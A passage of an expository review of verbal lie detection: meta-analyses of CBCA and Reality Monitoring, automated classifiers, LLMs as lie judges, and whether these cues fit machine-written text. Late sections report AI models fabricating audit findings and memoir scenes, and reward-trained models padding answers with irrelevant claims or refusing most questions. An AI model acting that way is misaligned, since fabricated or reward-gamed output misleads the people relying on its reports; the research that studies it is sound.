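Even without overfitting, an average can be too high if studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Suppose many teams test a useless cue, each with 30 truth tellers and 30 liars. Their estimates of *d* will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √(2/30), or 0.26. An estimate has to exceed about 0.52 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, the published average will be about 0.61.

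Now suppose the cue works slightly, with a true *d* of 0.2. The published average will then be about 0.64. Someone who reads only the journals cannot tell the useless cue from the weak one. With 100 people in each group, the two published averages fall to about 0.33 and 0.37, which are less exaggerated but no easier to tell apart.

Real journals are less strict than this, but the group size in the example is realistic. The studies in Oberlader and colleagues' meta-analysis had an average sample of about 61. Averages are especially unreliable for cues that few teams have tested, because one lucky result can dominate them. A large effect from three or four small studies is therefore suspect.

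Oberlader and colleagues tried to estimate how many results were missing using trim and fill, a method that adds imaginary studies to fill gaps in the spread of results. One version found no gaps. The other added 14 studies and lowered the effect from 1.03 to 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.91).

Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2019) published a correction to their meta-analysis, under the same title, because they had entered one unpublished study twice. Removing the duplicate lowered the overall effect only to 0.98, but it also eliminated the surprising finding that unpublished studies had larger effects than published ones.

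A larger reanalysis left the size of the effect uncertain. A simulation study had shown that the methods of the first meta-analysis could produce false positives up to 100% of the time when the data were biased. Oberlader (2019), in *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment*, therefore applied several other corrections to an updated set of 71 studies. Depending on the correction, the estimates ranged from no effect to a large one. After weighing the strengths and limits of each correction, she concluded that CBCA and RM have moderate to large effects. She also found that SCAN did not separate truth from lies.

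Vrij and colleagues defend CBCA and RM by pointing out that more than 20 laboratories have tested each method with adults, and more than 15 have tested CBCA with children. Testing by many laboratories protects well against the habits or errors of a single team, but less well against publication bias, which can affect every laboratory's results in the same way. Vrij and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a few laboratories have produced most of the research on newer interview methods, including the Verifiability Approach. They also knew of no studies of CBCA or RM outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries.

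An average of about 0.5 is a reasonable working figure for total scores, but it could be too high. Better evidence would come from researchers who commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data, as Verschuere and colleagues did in several of their experiments on detail.

### Judging detail and nothing else

Without help, people detect lies only slightly better than by guessing. Verschuere and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 54% across more than 24,000 people. They suspected that people do badly because they try to combine many weak and conflicting cues, so they asked judges in the main condition to rate only how detailed each statement was. In the first four of the nine studies, a control group rated how truthful each statement was, using whatever cues they liked.

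The first three studies used 64 written alibis from students at the University of Amsterdam. Half of the writers truthfully described their last 15 minutes on campus. The others, who had just staged the theft of an exam, pretended to have been there as ordinary students. In the two preregistered studies, 338 judges rated these alibis. Judges who looked only for detail, or only for checkable detail, rated the true alibis clearly higher, while the control group rated true and false alibis almost the same.

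Verschuere and colleagues report effects of 1.11 for detail and 1.05 for checkable detail. These can't be compared directly with the effects for CBCA, which are half as large, because they measure something different. The researchers divided the average difference between each judge's ratings of true and false statements by how much that difference varied between judges. A large value means that most judges rated the true statements higher, even if many individual statements overlap. To measure how well the ratings separated the statements, the researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi. This gave an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75 for the two kinds of detail, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.8 to 0.95. For the control group, the AUC was 0.61 in one study and 0.53 in the other.

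The researchers then chose the best cut-off in one study and applied it in the other. It classified 65% to 70% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for the control group. The two studies used different judges but the same alibis, so the cut-off carried over to new judges but was not tested on new accounts.

In other experiments, German interview transcripts about a search for someone at a bus stop produced a similar pattern, and telling judges that they were looking for lies did not weaken the effect. Judges who rated a poor cue, how often a speaker looked away, barely distinguished liars from truth tellers.

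In two further experiments, judges decided whether each statement was true. Those who considered only detail were right 58.9% of the time in one experiment and 66.4% in the other. Those who also considered feelings, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory were right 54.3% and 59.1% of the time. Using more criteria can therefore make a person's decisions less accurate, even though it can make a summed score more accurate. This is because a person has to weigh the criteria again for every statement, while a formula combines them consistently.

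The best result came from live interviews with 44 people. Four interviewers rated the detail in each account from 0 to 10 and judged it true if it scored at least 6. They correctly classified 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. Because the sample was so small, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

These experiments make it hard to attribute the link between detail and truthfulness to publication bias. But in all of them the researchers told people to lie, and the accounts were about events that honest people were willing and able to describe in detail. Verschuere and colleagues warn that other cues may work better elsewhere, such as in detecting fake news, and that liars with more at stake might add detail to seem credible.

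### What the difference says about memory

These averages don't show why liars give less detail. In the two mission experiments that Vrij and colleagues describe, liars left out details they could have given truthfully. Some or all of an effect of 0.5 may therefore come from people choosing to say less, so it doesn't prove that invention itself leaves detectable signs in an account.

The restraint and imagination explanations make different predictions about reasoning. A cautious liar should give less detail of most kinds, but has no obvious need to add inferences such as "I must have had my coat on". RM theory predicts more of these inferences in imagined accounts. Gancedo and colleagues found a difference of only 0.11 in the predicted direction, the weakest RM effect apart from affect. The RM prediction that is hardest to explain by restraint therefore has little support, although raters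 may also find reasoning harder to score than times and places.

Asking for checkable details widens the gap between truth tellers and liars, though it does not change what anyone remembers. This fits an explanation based on restraint better than one based on memory.

Researchers can also lead people to "remember" and sincerely describe events that never happened. Oberlader and colleagues excluded studies of these suggested memories from their meta-analysis. They argue that CBCA and RM cannot distinguish them from true memories, partly because people who believe their own accounts do not need to worry about seeming honest. The effects above therefore do not apply to sincere false memories, which resemble confabulation more closely than lies do.

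### From two averages to one statement

Even a reliable difference between groups does not provide a cutoff for judging one person. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, call it impossible to say how many details an honest account should contain. Some people are more talkative than others, and some events offer more to describe. Experiments spread these differences across both groups, so they largely cancel out, but they remain in a single case. Oberlader and colleagues cite studies in which a witness's familiarity with an event affected CBCA scores more than whether the account was true did.

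A cut-off for checkable details drawn from one experiment can fail in another. In the Amsterdam alibis, trained coders found an average of 8.3 checkable details in the true accounts and 3.5 in the false ones, which puts a midpoint cut-off at 5.9. In the Italian sick-note experiment, honest writers who had not been told about possible checks averaged 4.7, so this cut-off would misclassify the average one as lying. Honest writers who had been told averaged 11.0, well above the cut-off.

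The alibi counts also varied widely among the true accounts, with a standard deviation of 8.7, which is larger than their average. Since a count cannot fall below zero, many honest writers must have given very few checkable details while a few gave a great many. The midpoint formula would be misleading for such skewed counts.

Even if a rater has suitable comparison scores and they follow normal curves, the rater must still choose which errors to risk. The table shows this trade-off for the large effect in Oberlader and colleagues' original meta-analysis and for the more typical effect of 0.55.

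| Where the rater sets the cut-off | Result if *d* = 1.03 | Result if *d* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | Accepts 70% of true and 30% of invented accounts | Accepts 61% of true and 39% of invented accounts |
| Accepts 95% of true accounts | Also accepts 73% of invented ones | Also accepts 86% of invented ones |
| Accepts only 5% of invented accounts | Rejects 70% of true ones | Rejects 86% of true ones |
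| Accepts only 1% of invented accounts | Rejects 90% of true ones | Rejects 96% of true ones |

A stricter cut-off for judging accounts true leads the rater to accept fewer invented accounts but reject more true ones, and a more lenient cut-off does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the rater needs a better cue or evidence from outside the account.

Vrij, Palena and colleagues hoped to make individual judgements safer by adding signs of lying to the signs of truth. They expected truth tellers to report more complications, such as failing to find a friend who was waiting at another entrance. They expected liars to use more common knowledge, such as saying only that they spent a few hours at a museum, and to make more excuses for saying little, such as that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe. In a meta-analysis of 14 studies, complications had an effect of 0.51 to 0.62, compared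 with 0.28 to 0.45 for total details. Liars used more common knowledge and made more excuses, with effects of about 0.4 to 0.5.

A talkative liar may score well on total detail but also use stock descriptions and excuses, so scoring all three could help. Each cue is only modestly useful, though, and a true account of a short museum visit may contain no complications.

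## Computer searches for deception cues in human writing

Software can process thousands of texts and avoids two problems with human raters, who need training and may still score the same line differently. Researchers have automated the search for deception cues by counting words from fixed lists, training a classifier on texts already labelled true or deceptive, or asking a language model to judge. Trained classifiers are right about three times in four on the texts researchers usually give them, which is better than most hand scoring. But some of that accuracy probably comes from how researchers collected the texts.

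### Counting words

The most common word-counting program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). It looks up each word of a text in a dictionary sorted into psychological categories, such as negative emotion, time and the senses. The 2001 version has about 2,000 words in 72 categories. For most categories the output is a percentage, so a text of 120 words with six on the time list scores 5% for time. The program ignores context, so it counts "felt" the same way in "I felt the cold" and "I felt he was hiding something".

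In 2003, Matthew Newman and colleagues reported that liars use fewer exclusive words, such as "but", "except" and "without". They argued that drawing such distinctions takes mental effort that a liar can't spare. Later papers have muddled this finding. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, cite the 2003 study but write that exclusive words introduce ambiguity, which could suggest that liars use more of them. The pooled data support Newman's finding. Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2012), in *Linguistic Cues to Deception Assessed by Computer Programs*, found more exclusive words in true accounts across 12 studies (*d* = 0.36). Their full meta-analysis, *Are computers effective lie detectors?* (2015), also found this difference, but it was smaller (*d* = 0.24).

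The 2015 meta-analysis covers 79 cues from 44 studies. Some of its results are below, with accuracy again calculated as Φ(*d*/2).

| Cue | More common in | Effect | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | True accounts | 0.48 | 59% |
| Exclusive words | True accounts | 0.24 | 55% |
| Total number of words | True accounts | 0.24 | 55% |
| Words about hearing | True accounts | 0.17 | 53% |
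| First-person pronouns | True accounts | 0.14 | 53% |
| Sensory words overall | No reliable difference | 0.05 | 51% |
| Negations | Deceptive accounts | 0.15 | 53% |
| Anger words | Deceptive accounts | 0.27 | 55% |

Hauch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.26 even when they ignored its direction, which amounts to assuming that every cue worked as predicted. A single word category is therefore almost useless for judging one text.

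Time and space words did not differ reliably between lies and truths, although temporal information is the strongest Reality Monitoring (RM) criterion when people score it by hand (0.51). This may be partly because human raters can use the meaning of a sentence, which word counts don't capture. Another reason is that LIWC divides its counts by text length, which removes any difference that comes from liars saying less.

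Liars also used fewer words about thinking and reasoning, though RM theory predicts they would use more. Some cues reverse between groups of speakers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars used "I" less often than truth tellers in individualistic cultures but more often in collectivistic ones. A cut-off based on one population could therefore get liars and truth tellers backwards in another.

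### Recalled and imagined stories

Word counts also ignore the order in which a story unfolds. In *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022) developed a measure of this order called sequentiality and applied it to Hippocorpus, a set of about 7,000 short, diary-like stories. They had collected the stories from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Some described a memorable recent experience (recalled) and described it again several months later (retold). Others made up a story on the same topic (imagined).

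The imagined stories in Hippocorpus show what people write when they invent an experience on request, which is close to what RM theory is about. Although the dataset was not designed for studying lies, other researchers have since relabelled these stories "deceptive" and used them to train lie detectors.

Sequentiality measures how much the earlier part of a story helps a language model to predict the next sentence. Sap and colleagues used GPT-3, and calculated the measure as follows:

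1. Give the model only a short summary of the story, the "topic". Work out the probability it assigns to each token of the sentence and multiply these together. The result is *p*(*s* | topic), the probability of sentence *s* given the topic.
2. Do the same with the earlier sentences added after the summary. This gives *p*(*s* | topic, earlier sentences).
3. Take the logarithm of each probability, subtract the first from the second, and divide by *n*, the length of the sentence:

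sequentiality = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*s* | topic, earlier sentences) − log *p*(*s* | topic)].

4. Average the results over all sentences in the story.

If every token in a sentence has a probability of 0.02 given the summary alone, and 0.05 given the summary and the earlier sentences, sequentiality is log(0.05/0.02), or about 0.92. If the earlier sentences did not change these probabilities, it would be 0.

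In the lost-suitcase account, "My dark green suitcase never came out" should score fairly high, because the traveller has just described waiting at a carousel. The detail about the smell of floor polish should score lower, because nothing before it leads a reader to expect it.

Across 6,854 stories, imagined stories had the highest sequentiality, followed by retold and then recalled ones. This held whether the model received one, several or all of the earlier sentences. Sap and colleagues conclude that imagined stories follow the expected course of events more closely, while recalled stories include details from memory that depart from it. The CBCA criteria for unusual details and unexpected complications rest on a similar idea. In 240 stories that crowdworkers annotated sentence by sentence, sentences with major events also had lower sequentiality than those with no event.

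The two halves of the formula complicate this explanation. GPT-3 predicted real and imagined stories about equally well when given the summary and all the earlier sentences. The scores differed because sentences in imagined stories were harder to predict from the summary alone. A story can therefore score high because each sentence leads to the next, or because it strays from its summary.

The way the summaries were paired with stories might produce such a difference even if memory had no effect. The 6,854 stories had only 2,788 distinct topics, so many stories shared a summary. If the person who lived through an event also wrote its summary, the summary will probably fit their story better than a story that a stranger invented. Writing a new summary for every story by the same method would show how much of the difference remains.

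Sap and colleagues report that sequentiality separated the story types better than either half of the formula alone. That is plausible, because subtraction cancels whatever makes a sentence hard to predict in both conditions, such as a rare name. But they describe the gap mainly with significance tests and the share of variance explained, so it is hard to say how often sequentiality would classify a single story correctly. The measure is also harder to use as a test because a true story retold in writing months later scores more like an invented one.

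LIWC word counts for the same stories partly matched RM theory. Recalled and retold stories had higher proportions of time, space and concrete words than imagined ones. But they also had more words about cognitive processes, again the opposite of what the theory predicts.

### Training a classifier

Researchers can train a classifier to detect deception without a theory of lying. They give it texts labelled true or deceptive, and it learns which features go with which label. In logistic regression, a simple method, each word gets a weight, and the sum of the weights is converted into a probability that the text is deceptive. Researchers can also train a pretrained language model further on the labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning. They then test the classifier on texts it wasn't trained on. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language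 Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on Hippocorpus reached an AUC of 0.86 on such texts.

The largest review of this work is *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* by Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026). They combined results for 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), where guessing would give 50%. The review covers only human deception. The models came from only 97 datasets, which limits how varied the evidence is.

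Newer methods have barely improved accuracy. Fine-tuned language models and similar transformers were about 3.5 percentage points more accurate than older statistical methods such as logistic regression. Large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for an answer, were 1.2 points less accurate than the older methods.

The source of the texts mattered more. After adjustment for other differences, expected accuracy was 80.5% for texts from online experiments and 62.0% for texts from offline ones, such as laboratory interviews. The offline estimate is imprecise (interval 45% to 76%), but it is close to the 61% for typical hand-scored totals, many of which also come from laboratory experiments.

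Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of CBCA and RM at 70% and conclude that all methods of verbal lie detection share a ceiling of 70% to 75%. But their 70% corresponds to the effect size of 1.03 in the first meta-analysis by Oberlader's team, and overfitting probably inflated that effect. The more typical accuracy of 61% is well below the classifiers' average, so the methods' accuracies are less similar than a shared ceiling would imply.

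Researchers who train classifiers are more careful about overfitting. Only 0.5% of the 6,136 models in the wider review were tested on their own training texts. Researchers most often used cross-validation, in which they split a dataset into parts, trained on all but one, tested on the part left out, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This guards against chance patterns in individual texts, but it does not help if all the true texts in a dataset differ from all the deceptive ones for some reason other than honesty, because the test part will contain that difference too.

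Testing a model on a different dataset is stricter than cross-validation, but researchers did this for only 24% of the models. Expected accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average in these tests. Some classifiers did much worse, and Loconte and colleagues cite models that could recognise false opinions but did no better than chance on false plans.

Labels are another weakness. Only 12% of the reports used tasks in which researchers could fully check what people said, such as describing an object or a video. More often, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and assumed they complied. In about a quarter of the reports, the labels were inferences, for instance from a court's decision or a reader's impression.

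Uneven class sizes also made accuracy misleading. In a dataset where 90% of texts belong to one class, a program that always picks that class is right 90% of the time. Loconte and colleagues estimate that the average classifier would be right only 83.6% of the time on such a dataset.

### "Chicago" in fake hotel reviews

Researchers most often reuse a dataset of hotel reviews, which appears in 74 of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed. It contains 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels. The genuine reviews came from travel sites, mainly TripAdvisor, and paid crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones.

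Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained logistic regression on single words from these reviews. In cross-validation, it had an F1 score of 0.88, a measure that falls with both missed fakes and false alarms. Words that counted as strong evidence of a fake in all ten rounds included "Chicago", "luxury", "husband" and "vacation". Those that pointed to a genuine review included "street", "floor", "bathroom", "reviews" and "helpful".

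Naming the city is a sign of lying that few people would guess. Qu and colleagues think deceptive writers tend to name hotels and cities to sound convincing, but the way the dataset was collected could also produce this pattern. A traveller posting on a hotel's own TripAdvisor page doesn't need to say which city it is in, whereas a crowdworker asked to review a Chicago hotel has no such page around the text and little to go on besides the hotel's name and location.

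"Reviews" and "helpful" may be cues for a similar reason. Someone who posts on TripAdvisor has probably read other people's reviews there and may mention them. A classifier that relies on such words is partly detecting where a text was written.

City names were also among the strongest signs of a fake in a second set of hotel reviews, covering Houston, New York and Los Angeles. This result fits both explanations, because researchers again collected genuine reviews from travellers and fake ones from crowdworkers. A better test would be to have the same people write both true and false reviews on the same website.

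The Chicago classifier correctly labeled 74% of the reviews from the other three cities. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine reviews. Some of what it learned therefore applied to the other cities, and part of that may reflect differences between honest and dishonest writing. "Floor" and "bathroom", for example, are the kind of spatial detail that RM theory expects from someone who has stayed in the room. But the fake and genuine reviews also came from different kinds of writers and websites, so this dataset can't show how much of the 74% depends on honesty.

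### The same writers on the same topics

The DEFABEL corpora, for which Velutharambath and colleagues defined deception by the writer's belief instead of the facts, avoid this problem. The first corpus has 1,031 arguments in German. For the second and third, in German and English, the researchers controlled the task more tightly. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, such as "camels store fat in their humps" and "camels store water in their humps". Participants chose the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed it and gave their reasons. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said that the texts would appear in a public forum.

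The same person wrote both arguments on the same topic and the same website, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising the source. It also could not rely on whether a statement was true, because some participants sincerely believed the false statement and argued deceptively for the true one.

No linguistic cue correlated significantly with deception in any of the three corpora. The researchers ran the same analysis on four older English datasets and found significant cues, but these were weak and inconsistent. For example, a LIWC score for "authentic" language was higher in honest texts when people gave opinions on topics such as abortion, but higher in deceptive texts when they described their plans for the week.

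A null result like this does not rule out small effects. In their 2024 study of the first corpus, Velutharambath and colleagues tested 128 cues and used a stricter significance threshold because they ran so many tests. With 1,031 texts, a cue needed a correlation of about 0.11 to count as significant, or a *d* of about 0.23. Most of the word categories in Hauch's meta-analysis have effects of that size or smaller, so the study could easily have missed them, although it would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.5.

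Classifiers, which can combine many weak cues, also failed on the 754 texts that the 2024 study used for development. Logistic regression was right 59% of the time, but 65% of the texts were deceptive, so always answering "deceptive" would have been more accurate. A German language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the texts scored 65% because it labelled nearly all of them deceptive. The same kinds of classifier did well on some of the older datasets in the 2025 study, which led Velutharambath and colleagues to argue that earlier success came largely from accidental features of the data.

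These results are strong evidence against a general "language of lying" that appears whenever people write what they don't believe. They do not refute the psychologists' criteria, because RM and CBCA apply to accounts of events, and an argument about camels does not draw on a memory of anything that happened to the writer. A person can argue for either side without inventing a scene, and an investigator could check only the facts about camels. The writers also had little at stake, despite the promised bonus.

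### Asking a language model to judge

The simplest method is to ask a language model whether a text is deceptive. The model needs no training examples, although some researchers include a few in the prompt. Its accuracy varies greatly with the kind of text.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o, given some labelled examples, with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.

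| Texts | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from court trials | 79.6% | 76.3% |
| Descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked | 55.7% | 67.9% |
| Chicago hotel reviews | 74.5% | 88.1% |

GPT-4o led only on the trial dataset, and with just 121 clips, its three-point lead could easily be chance. The labels are also doubtful, because the dataset's creators based them on trial outcomes and treated a guilty verdict as a sign of deception. A model that does well on these transcripts may be good at predicting whom courts believe. The second dataset has better labels, because researchers told the speakers when to lie, but GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on it.

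Accuracy alone can also hide a strong preference for one answer. Qu and colleagues asked four models about the Chicago reviews without examples or hints. The counts below follow from the error rates in their paper.

| Model | Fakes caught (of 800) | Genuine reviews flagged (of 800) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 289 | 47 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 387 | 117 | 67% |
| Nova Pro | 155 | 73 | 55% |
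| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 290 | 68 | 64% |

Half of the reviews were fake, but the models called between 69% and 86% of all the reviews genuine. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias, and people have it too. Because of it, a model's judgment that a review is fake is more informative than its judgment that a review is genuine. When GPT-5 mini called a review fake, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed nearly two thirds of the fakes.

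A biased judge may still be able to tell the two groups apart. GPT-5 mini accepted 94% of the genuine reviews and 64% of the fakes, which gives a separation of *d* = Φ⁻¹(0.94) − Φ⁻¹(0.64), or about 1.2. With a cut-off midway between the groups, it would have been right about 73% of the time instead of 65%. This assumes normally distributed scores, and finding the right cut-off would require labelled reviews.

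When Qu and colleagues added descriptions of how fake and genuine reviews differ, for example that fakes dwell on luxury, the accuracy of all four models rose by two to five points. But language models had derived those descriptions from the words that logistic regression picked out in the same reviews, so they may partly reflect quirks of the dataset.

The bias can also reverse. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model's highest accuracy was 57.7%, for people talking about their feelings towards friends, where it had a truth bias of 71.7%. But it classified more than three quarters of people interviewed on suspicion of cheating as lying. On interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. A bias measured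 on one kind of text therefore can't simply be used to correct judgments of another.

Most of these models were the smaller, cheaper versions available at the time, and all are now at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do. In the DEFABEL tests, however, larger models still labelled most texts truthful, and asking them to reason step by step only moved the bias towards "deceptive".

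Velutharambath and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave for their answers. The models often treated a text as honest because its claims were correct or because it expressed personal opinions. Checking correctness would make sense if the aim were to find false statements instead of lies, but the verdict would then depend on the model's information about the subject, and the wording might contribute nothing.

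## Which reasons behind the cues hold for a language model

The psychologists' cues should work without fact-checking, because remembering, imagining and lying each affect what people say. Researchers have given five reasons why they do. People remember what they perceived, find detail hard to invent, keep a false story simple, fear that someone will check it, and want to seem credible. Each reason depends on a memory, an effort or a motive, so we have no reason to expect the corresponding cue to work on machine text unless the model has an equivalent.

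### Memory of perception

Reality Monitoring (RM) is a theory about remembered episodes. It would apply to a language model only if the model's true statements came from events it perceived and its false ones from imagination.

Most questions to a chatbot aren't about personally experienced events. A person who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia rarely remembers learning it, and "Canberra" contains no more sensory detail than the wrong answer, "Sydney". RM would be useless for judging that answer even if a person gave it. The same is true of drug doses, court rulings and dissertation titles.

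First-person stories contain the kind of detail that RM raters count. But no language model has stayed at a hotel, so it invents every account of its own stay. No cue can separate experienced accounts from invented ones when all of them are invented. If a guest supplies notes for the model to write up, some details will match the notes and others won't. The details then differ in whether the notes support them, but the model experienced none of them.

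This table gives one such story, written by a language model, and its scores. The scoring rules are the same as for the account of the suitcase lost on the way from Lisbon.

| Line | Sensory | Spatial | Temporal | Affect | Cognitive operations | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I landed in Boston from Chicago on Tuesday evening. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. The hall was bright, and the carousel hummed softly. | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
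| 3. I stood beside the belt for nearly an hour. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. My navy suitcase, with its red ribbon, never appeared. | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. My heart sank. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. At the baggage desk, a kind woman named Sarah handed me a form. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Two days later, a courier brought the suitcase to my door. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. The ribbon was still damp with rain. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
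| **Total** | **5** | **5** | **3** | **1** | **0** | **3** |

This account has an RM score of 14 in 70 words, compared with 11 in 68 words for the Lisbon account. Both contain three checkable activities, but an investigator checking this one would find no passenger, claim form or delivery. The Lisbon account was also an illustration, so the two totals can't be used to compare averages. They do show that an account doesn't lose points on this sheet just because nobody experienced the events it describes.

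### Telling its own words from supplied ones

A model does have two sources that somewhat resemble perception and imagination: the words a user supplies and the words it produces itself. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether six open models, all versions of Gemma 3 or Llama, could tell these apart. They had each model either copy the second word of a pair or, given only the first word, supply a second. Then they asked it whether the second word had come from outside or from itself.

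When the question came immediately, every model recognised all of its own words. The word was still in the model's input, so the model could look up the answer. In a second experiment, the models completed a block of pairs before the questions began. Accuracy fell to 47.6% for their own words and 66.4% for supplied ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ranjan and colleagues consider the second result consistent with RM theory, in which perceived items carry more features that identify their source. But a tendency to answer "supplied" would also raise one figure and lower the other. Without feedback on their answers, most of the models barely separated the two sources. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception, with a separation of about 2 on a scale equivalent to Cohen's *d*.

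The task measures whether a model can report a word's origin when asked, with the conversation available as evidence. Even a perfect score would not help someone who has only a finished text, because the word "river" looks the same whether the user typed it or the model produced it. According to RM theory, people use a memory's vividness to judge whether it is real, and that vividness should also show in how they describe it. These experiments could not test for such traces because they used single words, which leave no room for description. Knowing whether a statement came from the user or the model also doesn't establish whether it is true, since a user can supply a falsehood and a model can add a fact.

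### The effort of inventing detail

The cognitive criteria of Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) rest on the assumption that invention is hard work. They would apply to a language model only if false details were harder for it to produce than true ones. But a model produces both by the same steps, and there are far more false details to choose from. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a person's birthday, for which one date is correct and 364 are incorrect. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, often with specific answers such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be safer.

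*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a more elaborate fabrication. A model had to find out-of-place phrases that researchers had planted in documents. Given a large batch, it returned invented findings in the requested table format, each with a page number, a supposed quotation and a reason. In one document the planted phrase was "volcano dance", and the model reported "disco dance" in the right place.

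The amount of detail should therefore be a poor indicator of whether a model invented it. The same applies on a larger scale to a machine-drafted memoir.

### A memoir full of unconfirmed scenes

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined 366 daily entries that AI models had drafted in 2025 for a book about her life. The entries averaged about 543 words, and each told one anecdote. According to the surviving records, the models received a template, two sample entries with personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her archive. An AI auditor then compared each anecdote with her memoirs, talks and other documents.

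| Verdict on the anecdote | Entries |
|---|---|
| The record confirms the scene | 12 |
| Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 |
| No link to the record | 108 |
| The record contradicts it | 19 |

Verification failed for 354 entries (96.7%). Most of those that passed were about facts she had often shared in public, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. The contradicted scenes included a trip to Disney World with children she doesn't have and a keynote speech in Antarctica.

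A named colleague or a real employer counts in an account's favour under CBCA. In most of these entries, such details surrounded a scene the auditor judged invented. Renze did not score the entries for any cue, so the audit can't show whether the 12 confirmed entries read differently from the rest. Twelve would also be too few for a precise comparison.

She also had newer models rewrite 60 of the entries. With the original inputs, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any scene that the raters could confirm. GPT-5.4 then received passages from her archive and an instruction to use only corroborated material, and the raters confirmed only 10 of those 60 scenes. The software chose the passages by matching up to six keywords from the day's quotation. Many of them may have contained no suitable anecdote, so better source material might have helped more.

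The study covers one life, and its subject is also its author. A model assigned the original verdicts, and Renze herself ruled on only four points. When other models re-rated samples of 60 entries, nearly all entries failed again, but the ratings differed on the reason. The share with a real person or setting was 43% and 82% in two models' ratings, and 27% in those of a third, which was given only short excerpts of the archive. The finding that most entries mixed real people and settings with invented scenes is therefore much less certain than the failure rate. A scene that failed verification may still be true, since no archive records everything in a person's life.

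### Keeping the story simple

Liars' reasons for keeping a story short don't apply to a chatbot. It has no facial expression to control, and it can repeat a long story because its earlier answers normally stay in its input, so there is no reason to expect its false answers to be shorter than its true ones.

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were only a few words long, and told them to be as concise as possible. GPT-4 gave a needlessly long answer about half the time. On questions about research papers, long answers contained 27.6 percentage points less of the correct answer than short ones did. The models were also less certain when they gave long answers.

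Much of the extra text was padding. One model was asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, and answered "It is very large." Other answers repeated the question or listed several possibilities. This resembles hesitation more than a well-developed story, and a rater who counted places, times and sensations might find none. The models are also about two years old. The length of longer answers depends heavily on what the user asks for and how the developer trained the model, so the result does not justify treating every long answer as suspect.

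### Fear of being checked

The Verifiability Approach would work on a model only if the model avoided checkable details, and avoided them more when its details were false. In ordinary use, nothing happens to a chatbot if someone catches an error. The closest equivalent to being caught comes during training, when developers can reward a model for claims that pass an automatic fact check.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five such training methods and found no clear improvement in accuracy over the untrained model on a common set of tests. One method, FactGRPO, scores an answer partly by *S*/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims and *S* is the number that evidence supports. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73. One with 40 out of 50 is no more accurate but scores 40/51, or 0.78. For the same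 accuracy, the formula therefore favours answers with more claims, whether or not those claims answer the question. In 36% of the biographies from this method, Amatya and colleagues found supported claims that were irrelevant to the request.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the same problem with a similar reward. The trained model added general statements that were true but less relevant, and its answers beat the original model's only 36.9% of the time in comparisons of overall quality. Adding a reward for relevance raised that to 54.4%.

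Other rewards had the opposite effect on length. A model trained on short reference answers gave one-word replies when asked for long ones. Another method gave a point for declining to answer and subtracted one for an error, and its published model declined most questions on a test of short facts. Checking a model's answers during training can thus make it add checkable claims, drop them or refuse to answer. The number of checkable details might reflect the reward, but it has no fixed relation to whether a particular detail is false.

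### The wish to seem credible

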